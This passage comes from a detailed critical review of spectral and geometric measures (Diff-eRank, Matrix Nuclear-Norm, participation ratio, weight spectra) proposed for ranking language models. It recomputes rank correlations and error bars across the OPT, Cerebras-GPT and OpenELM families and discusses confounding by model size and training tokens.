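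For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed what they call reduced loss, which is the untrained model's loss minus the trained model's, so higher is better. Like Diff-eRank, it rises with each increase in model size on all four text sets. Both measures therefore put the five models in the same order as their parameter counts, which are already in the models' names.

A measure could still be useful if it separated models that loss barely distinguishes. Wei and colleagues claimed this for matrix entropy, which kept falling between the two largest Cerebras-GPT models after loss had levelled off. The OPT results on ordinary text suggest that Diff-eRank separates the largest models less well than loss does. On dolly-15k, the step from 6.7B to 13B accounts for 0.6% of the total rise in Diff-eRank but 5.6% of the total rise in reduced loss. Diff-eRank's share is also smaller on the other three datasets,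 though only slightly on OpenWebText2 (5.3% against 5.8%).

Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as stronger noise reduction in larger models. This is possible, but an experiment from the first version makes it harder to accept as it stands. When they shuffled or reversed the sentences of dolly-15k passages, matrix entropy fell. They suggest that this happened because the scrambled text carried less meaningful information. They therefore interpret lower entropy as better organisation when the model changes, but as less information when the text changes. Both could be true, but a researcher can't tell from the entropy alone which has happened.

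### Results on two benchmarks

Wei and colleagues tested whether Diff-eRank follows accuracy, which matters more for replacing benchmarks. They compared the two measures on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, and PIQA, which tests common sense about the physical world.

| Model | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA reduced loss | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | PIQA reduced loss | PIQA Diff-eRank |
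|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.276 | 5.734 | 1.410 | 0.619 | 6.472 | 4.647 |
| 1.3B | 0.332 | 6.138 | 2.140 | 0.714 | 6.928 | 6.294 |
| 2.7B | 0.370 | 6.204 | 2.338 | 0.733 | 6.999 | 6.774 |
| 6.7B | 0.360 | 6.258 | 2.280 | 0.756 | 7.077 | 6.950 |
| 13B | 0.366 | 6.236 | 3.032 | 0.767 | 7.068 | 7.267 |

They conclude that the three quantities generally rise together as models get larger, and regard the exceptions as normal outliers. They don't give rank correlations, but the table contains everything needed to work them out. On OpenBookQA, the models in order of increasing accuracy are 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 13B and 2.7B. In order of Diff-eRank they are 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 2.7B and 13B. Only the last two have changed places, so the correlation is 0.9. The full results are:

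| Rank correlation with accuracy | Diff-eRank | Model size | Reduced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Taken at face value, this is the best result for Diff-eRank in the OPT tests. Diff-eRank tracks accuracy at least as well as reduced loss does on both benchmarks, and better than model size does on OpenBookQA.

The PIQA result can't show that Diff-eRank detects anything beyond size, because size alone also ranks the models perfectly. Showing that would require models whose accuracy ranking differs from their size ranking. In this data, that happens only among the three largest models on OpenBookQA, where the 2.7B model beat both the 13B and 6.7B models. Diff-eRank's whole advantage over size comes from the order of those three.

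### What the models read

Both benchmark tests used labels, because Wei and colleagues joined each question to its correct answer. A researcher with new questions but no answers could not repeat the procedure. Wei and colleagues could have used the questions alone, or each question with all its answer choices, but they don't report trying either.

Like the other measure, reduced loss was computed using the answer key, but the comparison was still a poor test of loss. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which introduced OpenBookQA, reports that an average question has about 11.5 tokens and an average answer choice about 2.9. Roughly 80% of the tokens therefore belong to the question, so the loss mostly reflects how well the model predicts the wording of a science question, which is only loosely related to choosing the right answer.

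The reduced losses of the 6.7B and 13B models on OpenBookQA differ by only 0.022, so subtracting slightly different untrained losses could also have decided which came first. Someone choosing a model would look at the trained model's loss, preferably on much more text.

The short texts also limit Diff-eRank. After centring, a text of about 14 tokens can have an effective rank of at most 13. OPT tokenizes text differently from Mihaylov and colleagues, so the exact limit will differ slightly, but the limit explains why Diff-eRank is below 4 on OpenBookQA and above 50 on dolly-15k. Wei and colleagues cut dolly-15k passages to different lengths and found that matrix entropy rose with length and then levelled off. On texts as short as those in OpenBookQA, the models' order depends on small differences, such as the gap of only 0.058 in Diff-eRank between the 2.7B and 6.7B models.

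### Are the accuracy differences real?

An accuracy score has sampling error, because another set of similar questions would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, has a standard error of 4 percentage points (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

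OpenBookQA has a development set and a test set of 500 questions each. Wei and colleagues say only that they used the evaluation set, but their reported accuracies correspond exactly to 138, 166, 185, 180 and 183 correct answers out of 500. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 0.366 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The top three models are within 1 point of each other.

If we treat two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3 points. That is too large, because the models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the standard error of the paired difference. Wei and colleagues don't publish the individual answers, but we can work out the strongest evidence a five-question lead could give. Suppose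 2.7B and 6.7B got the same result on 495 questions, and 2.7B was right on all of the other five. If the models were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would still occur 1 time in 16, which misses the usual 1-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. Two real models would almost certainly disagree on more questions, which would make a five-question lead even less convincing.

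A few answers can therefore change which measure correlates best with accuracy. If the 6.7B model had answered six more questions correctly, it would have had the highest accuracy. The rank correlation would then have been 0.9 for reduced loss, 0.6 for Diff-eRank and still 0.7 for model size. If we treat the top three models as tied, the correlation is 0.89 for all three measures. The apparent advantage of Diff-eRank thus depends entirely on the order of the top three models, which the benchmark can't establish.

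The differences are also small in practice. Someone who chose the model with the highest Diff-eRank would have picked 13B, which got two fewer questions right than the best model, while choosing by reduced loss would have meant picking 6.7B, which got five fewer right.

The lower end of the ranking is more reliable but still uncertain. Guessing among four choices gives 25%, and the 125M model scored 27.6%, only 1.3 standard errors higher. The 9-point gap between the 125M and 13B models is about three standard errors, even when we treat the scores as independent. OpenBookQA scores therefore separate the smallest model from the largest, but most neighbouring models score too close together to separate.

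Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they evaluated OPT. On three other tasks, which had between 56 and 277 examples, performance changed unpredictably with model size, and they attribute this to the small number of examples. PIQA is probably a better guide because the models' accuracies on it span almost 15 points. But a benchmark of 2,000 questions would have a standard error of about 1 point at these accuracies, and the 6.7B and 13B models are only 1.1 points apart.

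Wei and colleagues give no error bars for any of the accuracies. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, says that omitting them is the general practice in language model evaluation.

### Why the last layer?

The results so far all use the last layer. Wei and colleagues also computed Diff-eRank at the first and middle layers, using dolly-15k:

| Layer | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
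|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.07 | 73.03 | 66.93 | 49.24 | 41.83 |
| Middle | 87.75 | 51.98 | 56.16 | 66.63 | 73.88 |
| Last | 54.35 | 76.39 | 83.02 | 89.60 | 89.81 |

Diff-eRank rises with model size only at the last layer. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layer is the right one to use, and they say early layers show no clear pattern.

But the first layer does show a clear trend in the opposite direction. Its values fall with each increase in model size, so their rank correlation with size is −1. At the middle layer the correlation is 0, because the 125M model has the highest value and the values for the other four models rise with size. A researcher who looked only at the first layer could have concluded that larger models remove less noise than smaller ones.

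Using this table to justify choosing the last layer is circular. The experiment was meant to test whether Diff-eRank rises with model size. If we choose the layer because Diff-eRank rises there, the rise can't also be independent evidence that the measure works.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole table. If the values had nothing to do with size and the layers were independent, at least one of three layers would put the models in perfect size order, rising or falling, about 5% of the time, and here two layers do. Diff-eRank does seem to be related to size in OPT, but whether it rises or falls with size depends on the layer. This makes it hard to treat "a higher Diff-eRank means a better model" as a general rule about what training does to hidden states.

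Wei and colleagues also give a reason for preferring the last layer that doesn't depend on the trend. They argue that it combines the processing of all the earlier layers and so holds the most complete information. This is plausible, since the model makes its predictions from that layer. But Skean and colleagues found that a middle layer nearly always did best on their 32 tasks, which suggests that the most useful information isn't always easiest to reach in the last layer.

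It would be better to choose the layer using one model family and then test the same choice on others. The last-layer value also rises with size in Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM, which is some evidence that the trend isn't specific to OPT.

### Training one model further

Comparisons between models of different sizes do not show whether Diff-eRank would track ability in a model of fixed size. Wei and colleagues ran a small test of this by continuing to train OPT-1.3B on cleaned Wikipedia text.

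| Stage | Diff-eRank | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.000 | 10.830 | 0.250 |
| OPT-1.3B before further training | 2.140 | 4.692 | 0.332 |
| Fully trained | 2.161 | 4.654 | 0.340 |
| Overfitting | 2.156 | 4.663 | 0.336 |

Diff-eRank and accuracy both rise until the model is fully trained, then fall slightly when it overfits, meaning that further training has started to make it worse on text it hasn't seen. Loss first falls and then rises slightly. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest that Diff-eRank could help to monitor training.

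Unlike the comparison between sizes, this design keeps the number of parameters and the untrained baseline fixed, so any change in Diff-eRank must come from the trained hidden states. Their effective rank fell by 0.021 as the model improved and rose by 0.005 when it began to overfit, as the compression view predicts.

But the changes in accuracy are far too small to show that the model's ability changed. The original OPT-1.3B has the same Diff-eRank and accuracy here as in the OpenBookQA test, so the accuracies almost certainly come from that test's 500 questions. If so, further training raised the number of correct answers from 166 to 170, and overfitting lowered it to 168.

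The first row adds little because an untrained model's Diff-eRank is zero by definition, as the baseline minus itself, and its accuracy is what guessing would give. The other three stages have only six possible orders, so an uninformative measure would match the order of accuracy one time in six. Loss also matches this order perfectly. A stronger test would use dozens of saved versions from one training run, and enough questions to tell whether accuracy had really changed.

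### How stable is the number?

Like the accuracies, Diff-eRank is noisy, because it depends on which texts the researcher draws. To check this, Wei and colleagues computed it for OPT-1.3B on Wikipedia samples of three sizes. They got 136.20 with 10,000 texts, 132.39 with 5,000 and 136.14 with 1,000, and concluded that sample size has an insignificant effect.

The differences between samples are small compared with most of the gaps between OPT models. On Wikipedia, the first three gaps between neighbouring models are all more than 12, several times the largest difference between samples. But the gap between 6.7B and 13B is only 1.79, which is almost the same as the standard deviation of the three sample results (1.782) and less than half their range.

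The order of 6.7B and 13B may still be more reliable than chance. If both models are run on the same texts, a sample that raises one value will probably raise the other, and much of the variation will cancel when the two are compared. To test this, one would draw several samples, compute Diff-eRank for both models on each, and count how often 13B has the higher value. Wei and colleagues report the check for only one model, which isn't enough to tell. They answer yes to the NeurIPS checklist question about whether the paper reports error bars or similar information, but this standard deviation is the only such figure they give.

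Wei and colleagues checked the earlier measure, matrix entropy, more thoroughly. They computed it for a 1.3B Cerebras-GPT model on three different samples of 10,000 Wikipedia texts and got 0.5786, 0.5788 and 0.5783. The next smaller model scored 0.5848, so the difference between models was more than ten times the difference between samples. This suggests that sampling is usually a minor problem with 10,000 ordinary texts. It is likely to be a larger problem on a benchmark with 500 short questions, for which they report no check.

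### The limits Wei and colleagues state

Wei and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from following Diff-eRank through all of pre-training, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, or through the later training that adapts it for use. They propose this as future work, along with using Diff-eRank to find parts of a model that developers could compress without losing much information. In the first version, they also called for tests on more models and datasets and on complicated reasoning tasks. Neither list includes the uncertainty in the accuracies or the use of the answer key.

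The Diff-eRank paper's title describes a metric for evaluating language models, but its conclusion about accuracy is more cautious. The paper reports that Diff-eRank generally follows loss and accuracy, "particularly as the model size scales within the same model family". Within a family, though, people can usually guess that the 13B model is better than the 125M one without a new measure.

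## Can the measures rank models from different families?

People choosing an open model usually start with a limit on memory or speed, which roughly fixes the size. Each family then has one or two models that fit, and the larger is normally better, so the choice is mostly between families. Models of similar size can differ greatly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B scores 45.3, DeepSeek-7B 48.2, Llama-3-8B 66.7, Qwen2.5-7B 74.2 and Ministral-3-8B 76.1. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 47.5, slightly more than Llama-2-7B, with a fourteenth of the parameters.

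Diff-eRank correctly ordered the OPT models by size, but ordering models within one family doesn't help much when comparing models from different families. For that, the same value, such as 80, also has to indicate similar ability in every family.

### Diff-eRank on Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM

Wei and colleagues also computed Diff-eRank for seven Cerebras-GPT models and four OpenELM models, using dolly-15k texts. For accuracy they averaged PIQA and Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. These are their results, sorted by accuracy:

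| Model | Accuracy | Diff-eRank | Reduced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-3B | 0.719 | 119.40 | 9.006 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 0.706 | 77.78 | 8.515 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 0.687 | 117.53 | 8.821 |
| Cerebras-GPT-6.7B | 0.671 | 67.13 | 8.534 |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.652 | 115.69 | 8.642 |
| Cerebras-GPT-2.7B | 0.630 | 53.90 | 8.324 |
| OpenELM-270M | 0.618 | 114.76 | 8.516 |
| Cerebras-GPT-1.3B | 0.593 | 46.00 | 8.073 |
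| Cerebras-GPT-590M | 0.563 | 45.90 | 7.789 |
| Cerebras-GPT-256M | 0.562 | 42.68 | 7.534 |
| Cerebras-GPT-111M | 0.541 | 42.48 | 7.154 |

Within each family, Diff-eRank and accuracy both rise with every increase in size. Diff-eRank also correctly ranks Cerebras-GPT-13B above the 6.7B model, a pair that reduced loss gets wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that Diff-eRank has potential for evaluating different model families, but they discuss only the trend within each family.

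Diff-eRank values are not comparable between families. OpenELM-270M has a Diff-eRank of 114.76 and Cerebras-GPT-13B has 77.78, although the Cerebras model is almost 9 points more accurate. The gap between these two values (37) is larger than the whole range of the Cerebras family (35). A rise of one percentage point in accuracy also goes with a rise of about 2.1 in Diff-eRank for Cerebras-GPT but only 0.5 for OpenELM.

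Wei and colleagues don't report a correlation over all 11 models, but their figures are enough to calculate one. Four models have the same rank on accuracy and Diff-eRank at the bottom, and OpenELM-3B is first on both. The other six are out of place by 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 positions. The squares of these add up to 28, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 28 / (11 × 120) = 0.87.

The same calculation gives 0.78 for model size and 0.88 for reduced loss. Much of Diff-eRank's 0.87 correlation across the two families comes from the four small Cerebras models, which any reasonable measure would put last. Among the seven most accurate models, where the families overlap, the correlations fall to 0.50 for Diff-eRank, 0.54 for reduced loss and 0.68 for size.

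Diff-eRank places the OpenELM model above the Cerebras-GPT model in all 28 pairs that contain one of each, and it is wrong in six. Placing all the OpenELM models above the Cerebras-GPT models and then sorting each family by size gives the same ranking of the 11 models without running any of them. Here, Diff-eRank adds only an ordering of the two families to what size already provides, and that ordering doesn't hold for every pair.

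Data on a third family suggest that even the advantage over size was partly luck. Wei and colleagues measured OPT on dolly-15k too, and they published PIQA accuracies for both OPT and Cerebras-GPT. This makes 35 pairs with one model from each family. The table gives the number of pairs that each measure puts in the wrong order:

| Families compared | Pairs | Diff-eRank | Model size | Reduced loss |
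|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM and Cerebras-GPT | 28 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| OPT and Cerebras-GPT | 35 | 7 | 2 (and 4 ties) | 2 |

OPT and Cerebras-GPT models of the same size have similar accuracy, so ranking them by size works well. Diff-eRank does worse because OPT models tend to have higher values at the same accuracy. The two 13B models score 0.767 and 0.766 on PIQA, but their Diff-eRanks are 89.81 and 77.78. Diff-eRank also ranks OPT-125M just above Cerebras-GPT-2.7B, which is 8 points more accurate. Some of the other wrongly ordered pairs are too close in accuracy for the error to matter much.

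Several factors could raise or lower the scores of a whole family. Diff-eRank is the effective rank of an untrained network minus that of the trained model, and the untrained value depends on the network's design and on how its developers set the initial weights. Tokenization also matters, because the representations of a text split into more tokens can spread over more directions. The published values give only the difference, so we can't tell from them which of these factors explains OpenELM's high scores.

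Reduced loss has a similar weakness. For both the smallest and the largest Cerebras model, the published figures imply an untrained loss of 10.825, the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over about 50,000 tokens. A family with a different vocabulary has a different untrained loss and a different average loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per character would avoid both problems, so these comparisons probably understate how well loss can rank models from different families.

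### Matrix Nuclear-Norm

Li, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Nuclear-Norm*, directly ranked released models from several developers. They wanted a faster substitute for matrix entropy, which took over 16 hours to calculate for Cerebras-GPT-13B, while their measure took 50 minutes.

The method starts with a table that has one row per token and one column per entry of the hidden state. As in Diff-eRank, they subtract the mean hidden state and scale each row to length 1. They then compute the length of each column, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, add up the D largest lengths and divide by the number of tokens L:

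Matrix Nuclear-Norm = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_D) / L.

The true nuclear norm of a table is the sum of its singular values, which are slow to compute. For centred data, they are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Column lengths are quick to compute, but they equal the singular values only if the columns are uncorrelated, which Li, Xia and colleagues state as an assumption.

This assumption is a serious problem for a measure of compression. For example, four tokens with the scaled hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) use two directions equally. Both columns have length 1.41, so the Matrix Nuclear-Norm is 2.83/4, or 0.71. If the four tokens instead lie on one diagonal line, two at (0.71, 0.71) and two at (−0.71, −0.71), the effective rank falls from 2 to 1 and the true nuclear norm falls from 2.83 to 2. But both columns still have length 1.41, so the Matrix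 Nuclear-Norm is still 0.71.

Lower values are meant to be better. Li, Xia and colleagues gave each model prompts from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and computed the measure on its responses. These are the averages:

| Models of about 7B | Value | Models of about 70B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.386 | Llama 2-70B | 0.397 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.388 | Llama 3-70B | 0.495 |
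| Vicuna-7B | 0.472 | Qwen 2-72B | 0.498 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.484 | Qwen 1.5-72B | 0.518 |
| Qwen 1.5-7B | 0.502 | | |
| Mistral-7B | 0.505 | | |
| Qwen 2-7B | 0.587 | | |

DeepSeek-7B ranks above all the larger models, including Llama 3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Qwen 2-7B ranks last. Within families, the larger model usually scores better. For example, Qwen 2 improves from 0.587 at 7B to 0.498 at 72B, and Llama 3 from 0.580 at 8B to 0.495 at 70B.

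The MMLU scores quoted at the start of this section cover three of the models that Li, Xia and colleagues tested, if theirs is the same general-purpose DeepSeek-7B:

| Model | Matrix Nuclear-Norm (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.386 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.484 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.580 | 66.7 |

The measure ranks DeepSeek-7B and Llama 2-7B in the right order, but they are only 3 points apart. It ranks Llama 3-8B last, although that model beats the other two by at least 18 points. If the 8B version of Llama 3 is that far ahead of DeepSeek-7B, the 70B version is very unlikely to be behind.

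Qwen2-7B's last place looks wrong too. *RankLLM* (2026) tested both models on the same 35,550 questions, and Qwen2-7B answered 53% correctly while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 34%. Matrix Nuclear-Norm puts Mistral-7B ahead by a wide margin. The two studies may have used different versions of Mistral-7B, but the change of version would have to make up a 19-point gap.

Li, Xia and colleagues interpret the ranking differently. They say some 7B models outperform larger ones because efficiency is "not solely determined by size", and they give architecture, training method and data as likely reasons. Small models can beat large ones, as the MMLU scores show. But Li, Xia and colleagues also describe the measure as a robust indicator of performance, and their ranking table doesn't include performance scores. Treating a surprising result as a discovery about efficiency requires other evidence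 that DeepSeek-7B is unusually efficient, because otherwise no ranking could count against the measure.

### Different texts and awkward models

Another problem with the comparison is that each model's value comes from its own responses. One model might answer in two sentences and another in a page of bullet points, and their hidden states would differ for that reason alone. Li, Xia and colleagues divide by length to reduce this effect. Their published values for Cerebras-GPT appear to include the division, but still change a lot with text length. The 111M model scores 0.457 on texts of 64 tokens and 0.913 on texts of 1,024.

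Length also changes the order of the models. Cerebras-GPT-13B ranks sixth of seven at 64 tokens, behind the 256M model, and first at 1,024 tokens. A model that usually writes long answers and one that usually writes short answers could therefore swap ranks if both had to write answers of the same length. Running all the models on one shared set of texts would have removed this problem, but not the problem of correlated columns.

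Even within one family, Matrix Nuclear-Norm tracks accuracy less consistently than matrix entropy, the measure it is meant to replace. On PIQA texts, matrix entropy ranks the seven Cerebras models in the same order as accuracy. With the sign reversed so that 1 means full agreement, the rank correlation between Matrix Nuclear-Norm and accuracy is 0.64 on PIQA, about 0.1 on OpenBookQA and −0.14 on Winogrande. Most of the disagreement comes from the 2.7B and 13B models, which Li, Xia and colleagues call anomalies that need closer examination.

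They also tested Pythia, a family of ten models from 14M to 12B parameters, but left the 14M, 31M and 1B models out of their trend analysis because their values fell outside the expected range. They suggest that small models are unstable, but this doesn't explain why they removed the 1B model and kept the smaller 70M, 160M and 410M models. On OpenWebText2, the full table in their appendix gives the 14M model the best value of all ten (0.504, against 0.511 for the 12B model), although the 14M model's loss is almost twice as high. Removing models because they depart from a trend makes the remaining ones fit it better. Someone choosing among unfamiliar models can't do this, because they don't know in advance which values are wrong.

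Li, Xia and colleagues list sensitivity to architecture and training as the first limitation of the measure, and say that it may cause inconsistencies across model designs. This is a serious limitation for comparing families, because they differ in both architecture and training.

*Combining Entropy and Matrix Nuclear Norm for Enhanced Evaluation* (Vo, 2024) proposes a weighted sum of the changes in entropy and nuclear norm between two models. The paper describes experiments on Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B but reports no numbers, so it provides no evidence that the combination works better. The user also has to choose the weights, which could change which model ranks higher.

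### Latent Performance Profiling

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, because all eight of their models read the same 100 prompts. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, two Llama 3 models, and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned and ranging from 0.5B to 14B parameters. For each model, they cut the prompts to different lengths and recorded the highest effective rank, the highest participation ratio, and the lowest average next-token entropy, which they call the entropy floor.

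They then correlated these three measures with scores on three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. All nine Pearson correlations were negative. Seven were between −0.75 and −0.65, and the weakest was about −0.32. Models with more concentrated hidden states or more confident predictions therefore tended to score higher, which is consistent with the compression view.

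Only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant, the one between the entropy floor and BBH (p = 0.03). It would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006. The entropy floor is also a measure of output probabilities, and neither of the hidden-state measures correlated significantly with any benchmark, even without correction.

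This is weak evidence for the measures, but it doesn't show that they fail. With eight models, a correlation of −0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to just above 0, so the results are compatible with both a close relationship and none. Five of the eight models also come from one family, so the data provide little evidence about whether the relationship holds across developers. A sample with one or two models from each of 30 families would be far more informative than a few more sizes of Qwen.

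The measurements were fairly repeatable. Chakraborty and colleagues recomputed them on instructions, human-written questions with answers, and Wikipedia articles. The rank correlations between the resulting model rankings were 0.88 to 1.00 for effective rank and 0.67 to 0.86 for participation ratio. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 hardly changed the ranking, although 10 prompts were too few. Capping the most extreme entries of the hidden states did not change the ranking.

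The ranking did change when they summarised each model by its lowest effective rank across prompt lengths instead of its highest, and the new ranking had a correlation of −0.31 with the old one. Using the mean or median kept the order almost the same, so the choice of the highest value isn't arbitrary. Still, a researcher with no benchmark scores would have to choose a summary in advance without knowing whether it was the right one.

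Effective rank can therefore be a stable property of a model, at least under a fixed procedure, without being a good guide to its ability. Llama-3B had the highest effective rank on all three sets of text and Qwen-14B the lowest. This is useful for describing how the two models differ, which fits Chakraborty and colleagues' proposal to use the measure as a complement to benchmarks.

They also looked for links to tasks they hadn't designed. Effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.69 with performance on Dyck languages, a task in which a model must close a sequence of brackets correctly. The correlation was in the direction they predicted but fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). However, closing brackets is a narrow skill, and effective rank did not correlate significantly with overall performance on BBH, a set of 23 tasks that includes this one.

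### Yadav's 15 language models

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) makes the most encouraging claim about comparing different families. It covers 15 language models from five families (GPT-2, OPT, Qwen, SmolLM and Phi). According to the abstract, a geometric measure correlates with "representation quality" at r = 0.69 (p = 0.004), while model size correlates at only 0.07. This would be almost exactly the result needed to justify replacing benchmarks if "representation quality" meant accuracy.

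Yadav defines "representation quality" as the participation ratio of the hidden states in the last layer. To measure it, Yadav ran the models on 2,000 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into four topics, and took the hidden state of each article's last token. The models never classified the articles, and Yadav states that this part of the study measures geometry and not accuracy.

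The geometric measure, which Yadav calls total compression, is

ln(participation ratio in the last layer / participation ratio in the first layer).

So the correlation compares the last layer's participation ratio with a formula that contains it. If every model had the same value in the first layer, the two would rise together perfectly, regardless of the models' abilities. The published table comes close to this, since its values imply that the first layer's participation ratio varies only from about 2 to 4, while the last layer's varies from 4.2 to 40.7.

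The correlation calculated from that table is 0.93, not 0.69. The figure for size is also hard to reproduce. "Size" here means the length of the hidden state, not the number of parameters, and its correlation in the table is 0.30 with total compression and 0.20 with the last layer's participation ratio. The missing accuracies are a bigger problem than these discrepancies, because this correlation can't show that the measure predicts performance, whatever its value.

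Accuracies reported elsewhere suggest that participation ratio doesn't rank models by ability. OPT-125M has the highest ratio of the 15 models, at 40.7. OPT-1.3B has a ratio of 21.2, but Wei and colleagues found it almost 10 points more accurate than OPT-125M on PIQA. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has the lowest ratio of the 15.

Yadav did measure accuracy in another experiment and found that it correlated strongly with the last layer's participation ratio. The experiment used eight models from four families, including BERT and RoBERTa, that read a whole text at once. After fine-tuning on SST-2, where models tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the correlation was −0.96. Ranking the models from lowest to highest participation ratio matched their order from most to least accurate, except that two pairs of neighbours were swapped. For four models fine-tuned on a harder task,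 judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.94.

These results show that a spectral measure can track accuracy across families in some settings. But this setting is special because fine-tuning with labels pushes each model's hidden states towards one cluster for each answer. With two possible answers, a model that separates them cleanly has most of the variance in its hidden states along a single line, so its participation ratio approaches 1. The best model in the experiment had a ratio of 1.27. The measure probably reflects how well the fine-tuning worked on that task, which isn't known when someone is choosing an open model for general use. After fine-tuning, the user also has labelled examples and could set some aside to test accuracy.

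It is also unclear whether a higher or lower participation ratio indicates a better model. In Yadav's experiments, fine-tuned text models are more accurate when the ratio in the last layer is lower, while image classifiers are more accurate when it is higher. Yadav assumes that higher is better for next-token predictors, but Chakraborty and colleagues found correlations in the opposite direction. Yadav suggests using the size of the change between layers and ignoring its direction, but this makes no difference for the 15 language models, whose values are all positive.

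### Recent models and larger samples

Most of the models in these studies are old. Even Chakraborty and colleagues, writing in 2026, used none released after 2024. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) tests a newer family, Qwen3.5, with a statistic computed from the models' weights instead of their hidden states. Lower values of the statistic went with higher MMLU-Pro scores (rank correlation −0.77). This result is encouraging for weight statistics, but it comes from a single family, where differences in model size could also explain it. The same statistic correlated with accuracy across several types of image classifier (−0.71) but not among vision transformers.

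The largest comparison across families also uses weights. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 499 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The predictions correlated significantly with the true rankings on all the benchmarks tested. On MMLU, they were more accurate than those of EmbedLLM, which uses hidden states.

But this method depends on benchmark scores. To predict a model's score, it finds the three models with the most similar weight spectra and averages their known scores, counting the closer ones more. If they scored 60, 64 and 68 and were equally close, the prediction would be 64. Public leaderboards contain many fine-tuned copies of the same base models, so the nearest neighbours may often be close relatives. The method could then predict scores accurately by identifying a model's family, without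 measuring ability at all. Removing every relative of a model before predicting its score would test this. Users might fill gaps in a leaderboard with this method, but they couldn't use it to judge the first model of a new family.

Loss has ranked models well in a broader test. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 base models (models without instruction tuning) compress scientific papers and code, and compared the results with their accuracy on 14,042 MMLU questions. Lower loss, which means better compression, went with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.884, 95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). The correlation was similar for each of the nine kinds of technical text (−0.883 to −0.853). Diff-eRank's correlation of 0.87 is about as strong, but it comes from 11 models in two families, and ranking those models by family and size would have given the same correlation.

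## What remains once model size and training data are accounted for?

Models usually perform better when they are larger or trained on more text. Size and training text can also change the geometry of the hidden states. An intrinsic measure could therefore correlate with ability across a set of models without adding anything to what their size and training text already suggest. Statisticians call this confounding. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size would not help find the best reader in a class of nine-year-olds.

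To avoid confounding, researchers need to compare models that have the same size and training but differ in ability, or use a statistical adjustment that imitates such a comparison. Wei and colleagues did neither for Diff-eRank, except that they trained one OPT model a little further. But the developers of the models they used published enough detail for a rough check.

### How much text each family saw

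Developers have to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 trained models, found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens. Researchers describe the trade-off with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

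L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from trained models, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model trains on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly constant because α and β are about equal.

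The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often far exceed this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for instance, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Every OPT model was trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique, according to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained models of every size on 20 tokens per parameter. In *OpenELM*, Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues (2024) trained all four of their models on about 1.5 trillion tokens.

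| Family | Sizes tested | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Width of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M to 13B | 300 billion at every size | 2,400 falling to 23 | 768 to 5,120 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B | 2.2 billion rising to 257 billion | about 20 at every size | 768 to 5,120 |
| OpenELM | 270M to 3B | 1.5 trillion at every size | 5,600 falling to 490 | 1,280 to 3,072 |

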